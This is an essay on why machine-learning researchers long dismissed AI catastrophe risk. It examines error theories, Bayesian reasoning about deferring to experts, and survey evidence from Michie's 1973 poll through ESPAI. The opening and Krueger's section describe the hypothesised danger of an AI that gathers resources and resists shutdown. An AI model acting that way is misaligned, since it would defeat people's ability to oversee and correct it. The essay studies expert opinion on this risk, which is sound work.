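# Why machine-learning researchers dismissed AI catastrophe risk: the explanations offered and the evidence for them

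## What an error theory is and what it has to show

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. One common argument for it rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine that planned better than people do would then have a reason to stop them from switching it off, whatever its goal. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The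 argument is still in dispute. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) reports that Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found a fragmented literature in which many bold claims lacked support.

For decades before that statement, most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, paid the risk little attention, and some prominent ones mocked it. "Dismissal" can mean rejecting the risk, ridiculing it, or not thinking it worth attention. We learn much more about an argument from a researcher who has studied it and found a flaw than from one who has never looked at it.

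Any dismissal by the researchers was a problem for people who found the argument persuasive, because the researchers knew far more about the machines than they did. Modest epistemology is the view that one should usually defer to experts over one's own reading of the arguments. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defended a strong version, in which people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally competent judge. In his example, two such judges, Adam and Beatrice, have shared all their reasons about whether a tree is an oak, and Adam still puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%, and Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since neither has grounds for thinking the other is wrong. On his view, the adjustment should be larger when the other person knows more. He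 compared the expert's brain to an atomic clock and the layperson's to a sundial, which is no use to anyone who can read the clock.

A person who still wants to disagree owes some account of the experts' mistake. In Econlib's *How confident should you be*, an economist who opposes federal deposit insurance describes taking that stand only after understanding why most other economists favour it. An error theory goes a step further than this. It is an account of why a group of people came to hold a mistaken view. (Moral philosophers use the same phrase for the doctrine that all moral claims are false, which is a separate matter.)

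Some writers have tried to do without an error theory. Luke Muehlhauser, who expected advanced AI to turn out very badly, asked in *Is my view contrarian?* whether AI researchers were the right experts to consult. A survey of the field's most-cited authors had suggested that they were less pessimistic than he was, but he had the impression that most of them knew current methods well and had thought little about long-term effects. He conceded that the alternative experts, people like himself who studied those effects, had no special record of successful forecasts. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that experts who disagree this sharply belong to an immature field, and that the only option left is to evaluate the arguments. That reply is fair when there are eminent people on both sides,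 but weaker for the years when few of them had voiced any worry. Muehlhauser's impression is already partly an error theory, since it explains the researchers' lack of concern by how little they had thought about long-term effects.

### Krueger's account

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, gave a full error theory in a short comment piece for *New Scientist*, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023; printed as *Facing AI extinction*). He writes that before 2012, when deep learning began its rapid rise, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons for their lack of concern were "cultural and historical".

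His explanation contains at least four separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Several waves of hype about AI had come to nothing by 2012. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving.
- When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to write them off as ignorant and to treat the worry as science fiction.
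- Researchers were often ignorant of the arguments themselves.
- No safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone, and researchers often dismissed the concern for that reason.

The claim about hype is historical, so dates and documents can help test it. A survey could check the claim about ignorance, which Krueger supports from his own experience. The claim about experiments differs from the other two because it doesn't necessarily describe a mistake. Giving little weight to predictions that nobody can test works well in most of science, and whether it is a mistake here depends on how good the untested arguments are.

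Krueger's testimony has some value of its own because he began by trusting his colleagues and lost that trust while working among them. That makes it better evidence than an outsider's diagnosis. But he is also an advocate. He has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI, and in January 2026 he wrote an essay titled *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

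### What an error theory does to the odds

An example with invented numbers helps show how much dismissal by experts should lower a person's confidence that the risk is real, and how much of that drop an error theory can undo.

Suppose someone who has read the arguments, but does not yet know what the experts think, believes there is a 20% chance that the risk is real. Suppose also that the experts are good but imperfect judges, with a 90% chance of dismissing the risk if it is not real and a 30% chance if it is. In 1,000 such situations, the risk would be real in 200, and the experts would dismiss it in 60 of those. It would not be real in the other 800, and they would dismiss it in 720 of those. The risk is therefore real in 60 of the 780 situations where the experts dismiss it, so learning that they dismiss it should lower this person's estimate from 20% to about 8%.

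Then the person accepts an error theory, which says that researchers would have dismissed the worry even if it were justified, because it sounded like a film plot or because the last wave of hype had embarrassed them. The person now puts the probability that researchers dismiss a real risk at 0.8, up from 0.3. On this estimate, they dismiss the risk in 160 of the 200 situations where it is real and, as before, in 720 of the 800 where it is not. The risk is therefore real in 160 of 880 dismissals, or about 18%.

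The error theory has brought the person nearly back to their starting estimate of 20%, and it cannot do much more than that. If experts dismissed real and unreal risks equally often, their dismissal would carry no information and the estimate would be exactly 20%. Because the theory only weakens the experts' testimony against the risk, whatever confidence the person started with has to come from arguments and evidence about AI.

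An error theory could push the figure above 20% only if experts were more likely to dismiss the risk when it was real than when it was not. Gregory Lewis doubted that expertise often works this way. He pointed out that a drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but these are easier to get when the drug does work, so even the company's biased studies tend somewhat towards the truth.

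Doubt about the theory also reduces its effect. Someone who thinks the theory is as likely to be true as false should use 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, and ends up at about 13%.

The calculation treats the experts' view as a single judgment. If a thousand researchers had each examined the question alone and rejected the risk, their agreement would be far stronger evidence than one researcher's opinion. But if most of them picked up the attitude from supervisors and colleagues, their agreement may count as only a few independent judgments. An error theory that traces dismissal to a shared culture therefore weakens the experts' testimony in a second way, because it implies that their judgments were less independent of one another.

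### Four tests

In the 1940s, the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis warned against a habit that error theories invite, which is explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that he is. Suppose a man has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether he is right, someone has to check his arithmetic, because speculating about his wish to be rich won't settle it. If the arithmetic is wrong, it may then be worth asking why he made the mistake. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis complained that the modern method assumes the error and goes straight to the psychology. He called this "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his summary, in which the Bulverist attributes the other man's beliefs to "causes and not reasons" and claims reasons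 for his own.

Taken strictly, this would rule out any error theory about AI researchers until someone had shown that the risk is real. But the arithmetic allows a smaller claim. If the evidence shows that researchers would have dismissed the risk whether or not it was real, we can conclude that their dismissal told us little, without saying that they were wrong. To conclude from that evidence that the risk is real would be Bulverism.

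Even the smaller claim is easy to make and hard to establish, because almost any view could have a discreditable cause. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Scott Alexander gave the example of colonising the moon. Decades of science-fiction films, or the defence companies that would win the contracts, might bias people in favour of it, and a dislike of technology might bias people against it, so anyone can pick the bias that suits their argument. Alexander thought such arguments were worth making in a few cases, such as when the listener doesn't already know about the bias, when someone can quantify it, or when a less biased source is available.

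An error theory about the researchers deserves belief to the extent that it passes four tests:

- The evidence for it does not presuppose that they were in error.
- It fits the facts about who dismissed the risk, and when.
- It predicts something that rival explanations do not. One rival is the no-error explanation, on which researchers' lack of concern was a reasonable response to the evidence they had.
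- Its supporters apply the same standard to their own side.

The demand for independent evidence comes from the philosophy of disagreement. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examined when a person may discount an opponent as biased. In the worst method, which he called Dogmatic Dismissal, a person assumes their own view is correct, concludes that their opponent is mistaken, and attributes the mistake to bias because the opponent is neither ignorant nor stupid. This reasoning would let anyone dismiss any opponent, however well qualified. Ballantyne took a better case from David Christensen. At a school music contest, the man in the next seat insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener can discount his opinion without first deciding who played better. Ballantyne added that this may no longer hold if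 the father is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. AI researchers are in something like that father's position, because they have a stake in their field's good name but also have technical knowledge that might correct for any resulting bias.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) offers an error theory that fails this test. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, lists more causes than Krueger does, including expertise in the wrong subfield, ignorance of the literature, familiarity with only the weaker arguments, and conflicts of interest. Several of these may well be real. But he modelled his definition of "AI risk denial" on climate change denial, as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. By consensus he chiefly meant the view of the AI safety community, whose members were already convinced of the risk. His definition therefore assumes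 that anyone who doubts the risk is wrong and leaves only the cause of the error to be explained.

Facts about who worried and when matter because a cause that acted on the whole field cannot explain why some of its members worried and others did not. If failed hype made researchers wary, those who lived through the failures should have been warier than those who arrived later. Predictions matter most when two explanations fit the same facts. Krueger's claim about ignorance and the no-error explanation both allow for a field full of unworried people, but they predict different results when those people read the arguments carefully. If ignorance was the cause, many of them should become more worried, whereas people who had already weighed the arguments and found them weak should mostly keep their views.

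The test of equal treatment is the one people are worst at applying to themselves. Ballantyne reviewed psychological research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in oneself. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. He compared this to a pilot at high altitude who knows that thin air impairs judgement while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed, and who therefore needs an oxygen detector. Gregory Lewis noted that most crackpots can explain why the mainstream fails to understand them, and he asked anyone who would debunk a body of experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political biases does little to support an amateur economist, who probably has them too and knows less economics.

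People who dismiss the risk have error theories of their own. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to unwelcome science by sowing doubt about it. He argued that AI companies flood public debate with talk of future dangers. A reader who believes that researchers dismissed the risk to protect their funding, when the only evidence is that they had funding to protect, has no grounds for rejecting Kayser-Bril's theory, which offers an equally plain motive.

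## How dismissive researchers were before 2023

Rejection, ridicule and inattention leave different kinds of evidence. Researchers who reject the risk give it a very low probability when asked. Ridicule appears in public remarks, but a person can mock a worry without estimating its likelihood. Inattention is the hardest to document, because people who never think about a subject rarely write about it and might give almost any answer to a survey question about it.

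The oldest figures come from a poll that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, published in 1973, shortly before the field's funding and reputation collapsed in the first AI winter. He polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Among those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom cited this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a poll they ran four decades after Michie's. Michie described his poll in only a few lines, so it is weak evidence, but his respondents clearly disagreed about the risk.

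### What researchers said in public

The nearest thing to an official view came from a panel of leading researchers. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened it in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reported "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panelists were equally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves.

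The subgroup that studied these concerns wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to share the reasons for their "overall comfort". Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons in their interim report, but they recorded a shared view that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could show how likely one was. The panelists had considered the idea and rejected it as improbable, but they remained open to further work on it.

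About five years later, Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had favoured careful study but felt no great urgency. He said the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panelists as too alarmist. By the time he wrote this, he saw a change of mood among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear.

Individual researchers could be much blunter. In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing questions to AI researchers and a few other scholars for a community blog, and he published answers from more than thirty people. One question asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done" AI, by which Kruel meant self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe. Pat Hayes, known for his work on knowledge representation, put it at zero and called the idea ludicrous. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at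 University College London, thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, said 0.01% for the current century, and Tim Finin of the University of Maryland said 0.1%.

Others were less dismissive. Kevin Korb of Monash University called research on the risks of self-modifying AI the key issue in AI ethics. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had long been surprised that people were not more concerned, although he was not worried himself because the problems of AI still looked so difficult. Even Nilsson, who gave a very low estimate, wanted safety work to proceed alongside work on general AI and to grow as general AI came nearer.

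Kruel wrote to whichever well-known people he could find, so his collection is weak evidence of how common each view was. Some of the refusals are as informative as the answers, because they were not based on examining the argument and finding a flaw in it. One expert admitted that they ought to know more about the subject, and so would not give a firm opinion in public, though they might in a bar. Another thought that speculation about AI's impact was best left to science-fiction writers.

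The best-known remark of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day colonise Mars and overcrowd it, but nobody could do anything productive about that now. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, so he was defending inattention to the risk rather than rejecting it. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he told a conference a year later that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This shorter version sounds like a rejection of the risk. Both versions were mocking, and a young researcher who heard only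 the joke would have learned that serious people laughed at the subject.

### What they said in surveys

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies (31%). They asked respondents to assume that there would at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave the worst outcome 18%.

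That average depends heavily on who was in the sample. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended a conference on either the philosophy and theory of AI or artificial general intelligence. These two groups averaged 18% and 24%, respectively. The other two groups mostly did technical work in ordinary AI. The 26 respondents from the Greek AI association averaged 6%, and the 29 from a list of the field's 100 most-cited living authors averaged 8%.

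Even the 8% may not describe a typical opinion, because a few high answers can raise an average. If four of the 29 authors had said 58% and the other 25 had said zero, the average would still have been 8%. Sceptics may also have chosen not to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got answers from three. On the whole, these three did not expect advanced AI later than the other respondents did, but the comparison covered only dates, so it could not show whether non-respondents were less worried.

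In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the AAAI, established researchers honoured by the society, on when they expected superintelligence. He presented the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, or 41% of those he asked. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

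All of those options concern timing. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who expected it in 2400 and looked forward to it. The results are also consistent with the earlier poll, in which the most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, 34 years after Etzioni asked his question. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation of the danger that made Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influential. Etzioni's poll is good evidence that senior researchers thought superintelligence was distant, but three-quarters of respondents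 still expected it to arrive eventually.

The largest surveys are part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. She and her colleagues invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 researchers responded, about 21% of those invited. In 2022, 738 responded, about 17%. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided their probability among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". ESPAI used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability given to the worst outcome was 5% in both years.

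In 2022 Grace also asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without telling them to assume anything. The median was again 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Other respondents, chosen at random, gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its outcome cannot be more likely. The mismatch is a reason to treat these medians as rough.

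### The dispute over ESPAI's method

The 5% median is well above Hayes's zero, but critics have questioned whether it reflects what researchers believe. Most of the criticism followed the 2023 round, which Grace extended to six publication venues. The objections also apply to the earlier rounds, because she kept the method and most of the questions nearly unchanged.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that a machine will be built that can outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks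 carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did answer, but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

Dietterich's point about assumptions holds for the 2016 result, which came entirely from a question of the kind he describes. It applies less to the 2022 result, because the question without the assumption produced the same median. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that they are still worth collecting because people had often assumed or said that nobody working in AI was worried. A survey can refute that claim even if the forecasts in it are only guesses.

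Response bias could also make surveys exaggerate the field's concern, if researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. About 40% of the 2023 respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. With that bias, a true share of about 18% would be enough to produce that figure. The median would also fall, because a group that made up half the respondents would be only a quarter of the field. A bias of that size would therefore overturn the claim that the typical researcher put the risk at 5%, but a substantial minority would still have taken the risk seriously.

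Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is much smaller. Her invitations describe the topic only as the future of AI progress, and she pays respondents, which should attract some who have no interest in the risk. In 2023 about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI is unlikely to have drawn these people to the survey, and their median was also 5%.

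This last check is the strongest of Grace's answers, but it misses any researcher who finds the subject silly, recognises the organisers and deletes the email. She knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. When she later gave people who declined a way to say why, only 12 replied, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, guessed that a different group would be missing from the sample, busy senior people. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work.

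The wording of the questions also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022 respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. When asked the similar question of when every occupation would be fully automated, they gave an even chance by 2164. To their credit, Grace and colleagues tested such variations deliberately and published the results, but a gap of a century means that many respondents had no settled forecast.

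People unused to estimating small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far lower. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group's estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a respondent who believes the risk is tiny and wants to give a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Both replies are reasonable, but an estimate that could change so much when the question is asked differently is a poor measure of conviction, even if it is enough to show that the respondent did not think the idea absurd.

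### Private estimates and public silence

Half of the researchers who answered the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but very few of them worked on the problem. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe. Grace's invitation list for that year's survey, drawn from just two conferences, must have included more than 4,000 people.

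Part of the contrast disappears on a closer look at what researchers believed. In 2016 Grace's team also asked about Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI might do great harm by pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly. About 70% of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Many researchers seem to have thought the problem was real but could wait, much as Ng did in the longer version of his remark.

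The private answers and the public remarks also came from different people. The 2009 panelists, Ng and Etzioni were prominent figures speaking under their own names, while most ESPAI respondents were ordinary researchers who had published conference papers and were replying in confidence. A field in which a few eminent people are scornful and many others are mildly concerned will look scornful from outside, because journalists interview the eminent people.

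The 5% may also not have reflected a firmly held belief. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject, and first met the question on a web form, had to give a number within a minute or so. They didn't have to remember it or consider what it implied for their work. This would explain why respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median as everyone else. If so, the survey recorded open-mindedness among people who ordinarily paid the subject little attention.

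Researchers may also have kept quiet because each believed the others would think them foolish. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt a view that they wrongly think the others hold. In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked them both for their own views on a series of controversial statements and for their guesses of how many colleagues agreed. Of the 480 responses, collected in May and June, 327 came from the active researchers the survey targeted, or about 5% of that population.

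Of those 327, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% could agree that it is plausible. Still, these respondents belonged to a mainstream technical community whose members seldom made such a claim in public, and they agreed to it in confidence some months before ChatGPT appeared.

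NLP researchers' guesses about one another's views could be badly wrong. Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The large companies that promoted scaling were very visible, which may have led respondents to overestimate how popular the view was. This error of 30 percentage points shows that a technical community can misjudge its own opinions even on a subject its members discuss every day. It doesn't prove that researchers also misjudged how many of their colleagues feared a catastrophe, but they seldom discussed that subject, so their impressions of what everyone thought about it deserve little trust.

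### Was there ever a consensus against the risk?

In May 2015, a few months after Ng's interview, Scott Alexander published a blog post, *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, which disputed the common story that outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried while the experts were not. He quoted about a dozen researchers who had voiced concern, among them Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He also argued that the supposed sceptics and believers hardly disagreed. He wrote that both camps thought nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem.

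If Alexander was right, an error theory has less to explain. The calculation that lowers an outsider's estimate from 20% to 8% is based on the premise that experts dismissed the risk. If they were divided or had never considered it, the estimate falls much less.

Alexander's list alone cannot show what was typical, because he picked the names for being worried, and a field of many thousands will contain a dozen people who hold almost any view. It does refute the claim that no expert was concerned. The surveys are better evidence of typical opinion, and on the whole they support him. Michie's respondents were split in the early 1970s. The most-cited authors gave the worst outcome an average probability of 8% in 2013, and the first ESPAI, which Grace ran the year after Alexander's post, found a median of 5% in a much larger group. Even allowing for the kind of response bias that Christiano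 considered, the field does not appear to have agreed that the risk was negligible.

The evidence is weakest for the years before deep learning took off. Two surveys from those years asked about the risk, but both were small and drew on people already interested in advanced AI, so neither represents the field as a whole. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned 35 at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. The AAAI panel's report comes close to the consensus that Alexander denied. The panel was small, but its members were leading figures in the field, and they wanted the public to know that experts thought loss of control unlikely. Selman's recollection suggests that the consensus had weakened by the time Alexander wrote, which would make his description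 more accurate for 2015 than for 2009.

The claim that both camps already agreed on what to do is more doubtful. William Uther, one of the researchers who replied to Kruel, did take the position Alexander describes. He thought safety was a worthwhile goal for a small number of people, but not an urgent one. Nilsson wanted a little more work on it, growing over time. But when Kruel asked whether it was important to make AI safe before building general intelligence, Finin answered no. When he asked how much money the risks called for, Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, answered "no more". Ng also saw nothing productive for anyone to do. Even researchers who agreed that a few people should work on the problem could each assume that others would do it.

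## The possibility that researchers made no error

The researchers who thought that work on the risk could wait may have been right, given what they knew. Every error theory has to do better than this no-error explanation, which rests on four premises:

- Human-level AI was decades or centuries away.
- Nobody knew how it would work, so safety researchers had nothing to work on.
- Other harms from AI were nearer and more certain.
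- The published arguments for a catastrophe had gaps.

If all four were true, researchers could reasonably ignore the risk without deciding that it was zero. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about the risk, says he once held beliefs like these.

### What researchers gave as their reasons

In the 2016 survey, Katja Grace's team asked some respondents to what extent misunderstandings of AI research caused people's concerns about future AI risks, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 people who answered the first question, 74 also answered the second. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts their answers by type. The counts add up to 102 because some answers fit more than one type.

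| Misunderstanding described | Answers |
|---|---|
| Underestimating the distance to general AI at the current rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control us or be in conflict with us | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to generality and open-ended tasks | 9 |
| Expecting AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| Taking too much from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
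| Expecting sudden or surprising events | 5 |
| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |
| Relying on poor reporting | 5 |
| Wrongly equating intelligence with something else | 4 |
| Other ignorance of AI | 4 |
| Underestimating systemic social risks | 2 |
| Overestimating the distance to strong AI | 2 |
| Other | 12 |

Three of the four largest groups, with 32 mentions between them, concern how far AI still had to go. Grace (2017) thought they expressed a single view. In her paraphrase, AI looks impressive in the few examples people see, but those examples are a large part of what it can do, and it often fails on slight variations of them. On this view, even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat would be a wildly ambitious project. Grace thought it would be shocking if she were right about the state of the art and machine-learning researchers were wrong, so she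 tentatively moved her own expectations later.

The answers are weaker evidence of why the respondents themselves were not more worried. The question was about other people's mistakes, and as Grace admitted, "people's concerns" could mean either Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals or newspaper stories about killer robots. She also suspected that respondents had misjudged the disagreement. In her experience, AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they think anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon. If she was right, the most common complaint was about a forecast that many worried people had not made.

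### How distant human-level AI looked

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a large AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, held the strongest form of the first premise. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a program could label pictures of cats without knowing what a cat was, and that faster computers would not give it intentions or an understanding of the world. By May 2019, according to *AI has been delayed*, he did not expect a machine with intelligence as versatile as a human's before 2300.

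*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) combined the forecasts of researchers surveyed in 2016 and found an even chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. Individual respondents were also unsure. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until there was a 10% chance of such AI, the median answer was 15. When it asked other respondents for the chance within 20 years, the median was 10%. So "decades away", unlike "centuries away", was a fair summary of the field's best guess, though a typical respondent allowed that such AI might be much closer.

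Brooks's own evidence also supported uncertainty. In the 2014 article he called the time scale "a completely open question" and cited a study of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's. If nobody could forecast when human-level AI would arrive, a forecast of several centuries was no more reliable than one of twenty years.

Some of the field's forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, within 35 years. AI systems did so in 2025. Respondents also gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee within about six years, but no robot could do that by 2022. Researchers determined to see AI as distant should have consistently set dates that were too late. These two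 forecasts look more like honest guesses about a subject that nobody could forecast well.

Brooks (2026) scored his own 2018 predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and judged that they had held up well and had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but had no idea that it would be large language models. Later in 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he noted that no robot could yet reliably help an elderly person out of bed.

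That record supports his view that machines spread slowly through the physical world, since most of the predictions concern cars, robots and rockets. It gives much weaker support to the idea that we will be safe for centuries from AI that works mainly through software. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Less than ten years later, AI systems were writing long programs.

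### Whether there was anything to work on

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, illustrated the second premise best. Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his reply to Alexander Kruel, in which he compared designing specific protections against general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman did not object to raising awareness or exploring possibilities, but he thought that safety had to be "addressed in context" and that the context was still absurdly speculative.

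The comparison was fair for much of the field's history. A researcher in 1990 who wanted to make human-level AI safe would have had to guess what kind of program it would be, and would probably have guessed wrong. By the mid-2010s there were more promising places to start. In Scientific American, Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what that person values. He said that this work was in its infancy but had already produced some practical algorithms. Andrew Ng had written an early paper on such algorithms with Russell in 2000, fifteen years before he said he saw nothing productive to do about evil AI.

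In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots. This shows that researchers could learn something useful about safety before anyone had built the systems they worried about, though it doesn't prove that the method will control much more capable systems.

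Brooks objected to another kind of safety research, the attempt to prove mathematically that an AI system shares human goals. He wrote that large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program secure against hackers, so they would prove very little about a large AI system. He added that people had lived safely with horses for thousands of years without theorems about them. His doubts about proof were reasonable, but they don't apply to experiments like Christiano's. Horses are also a poor comparison, because people have always been able to outwit them and might not be able to outwit advanced AI.

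### Nearer and more certain harms

The third premise is about priorities. Four working AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued for it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 response to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They argued that governments and academics have limited attention, and that researchers had already documented harms such as surveillance by facial recognition. They considered extinction by a superintelligent AI very unlikely by comparison.

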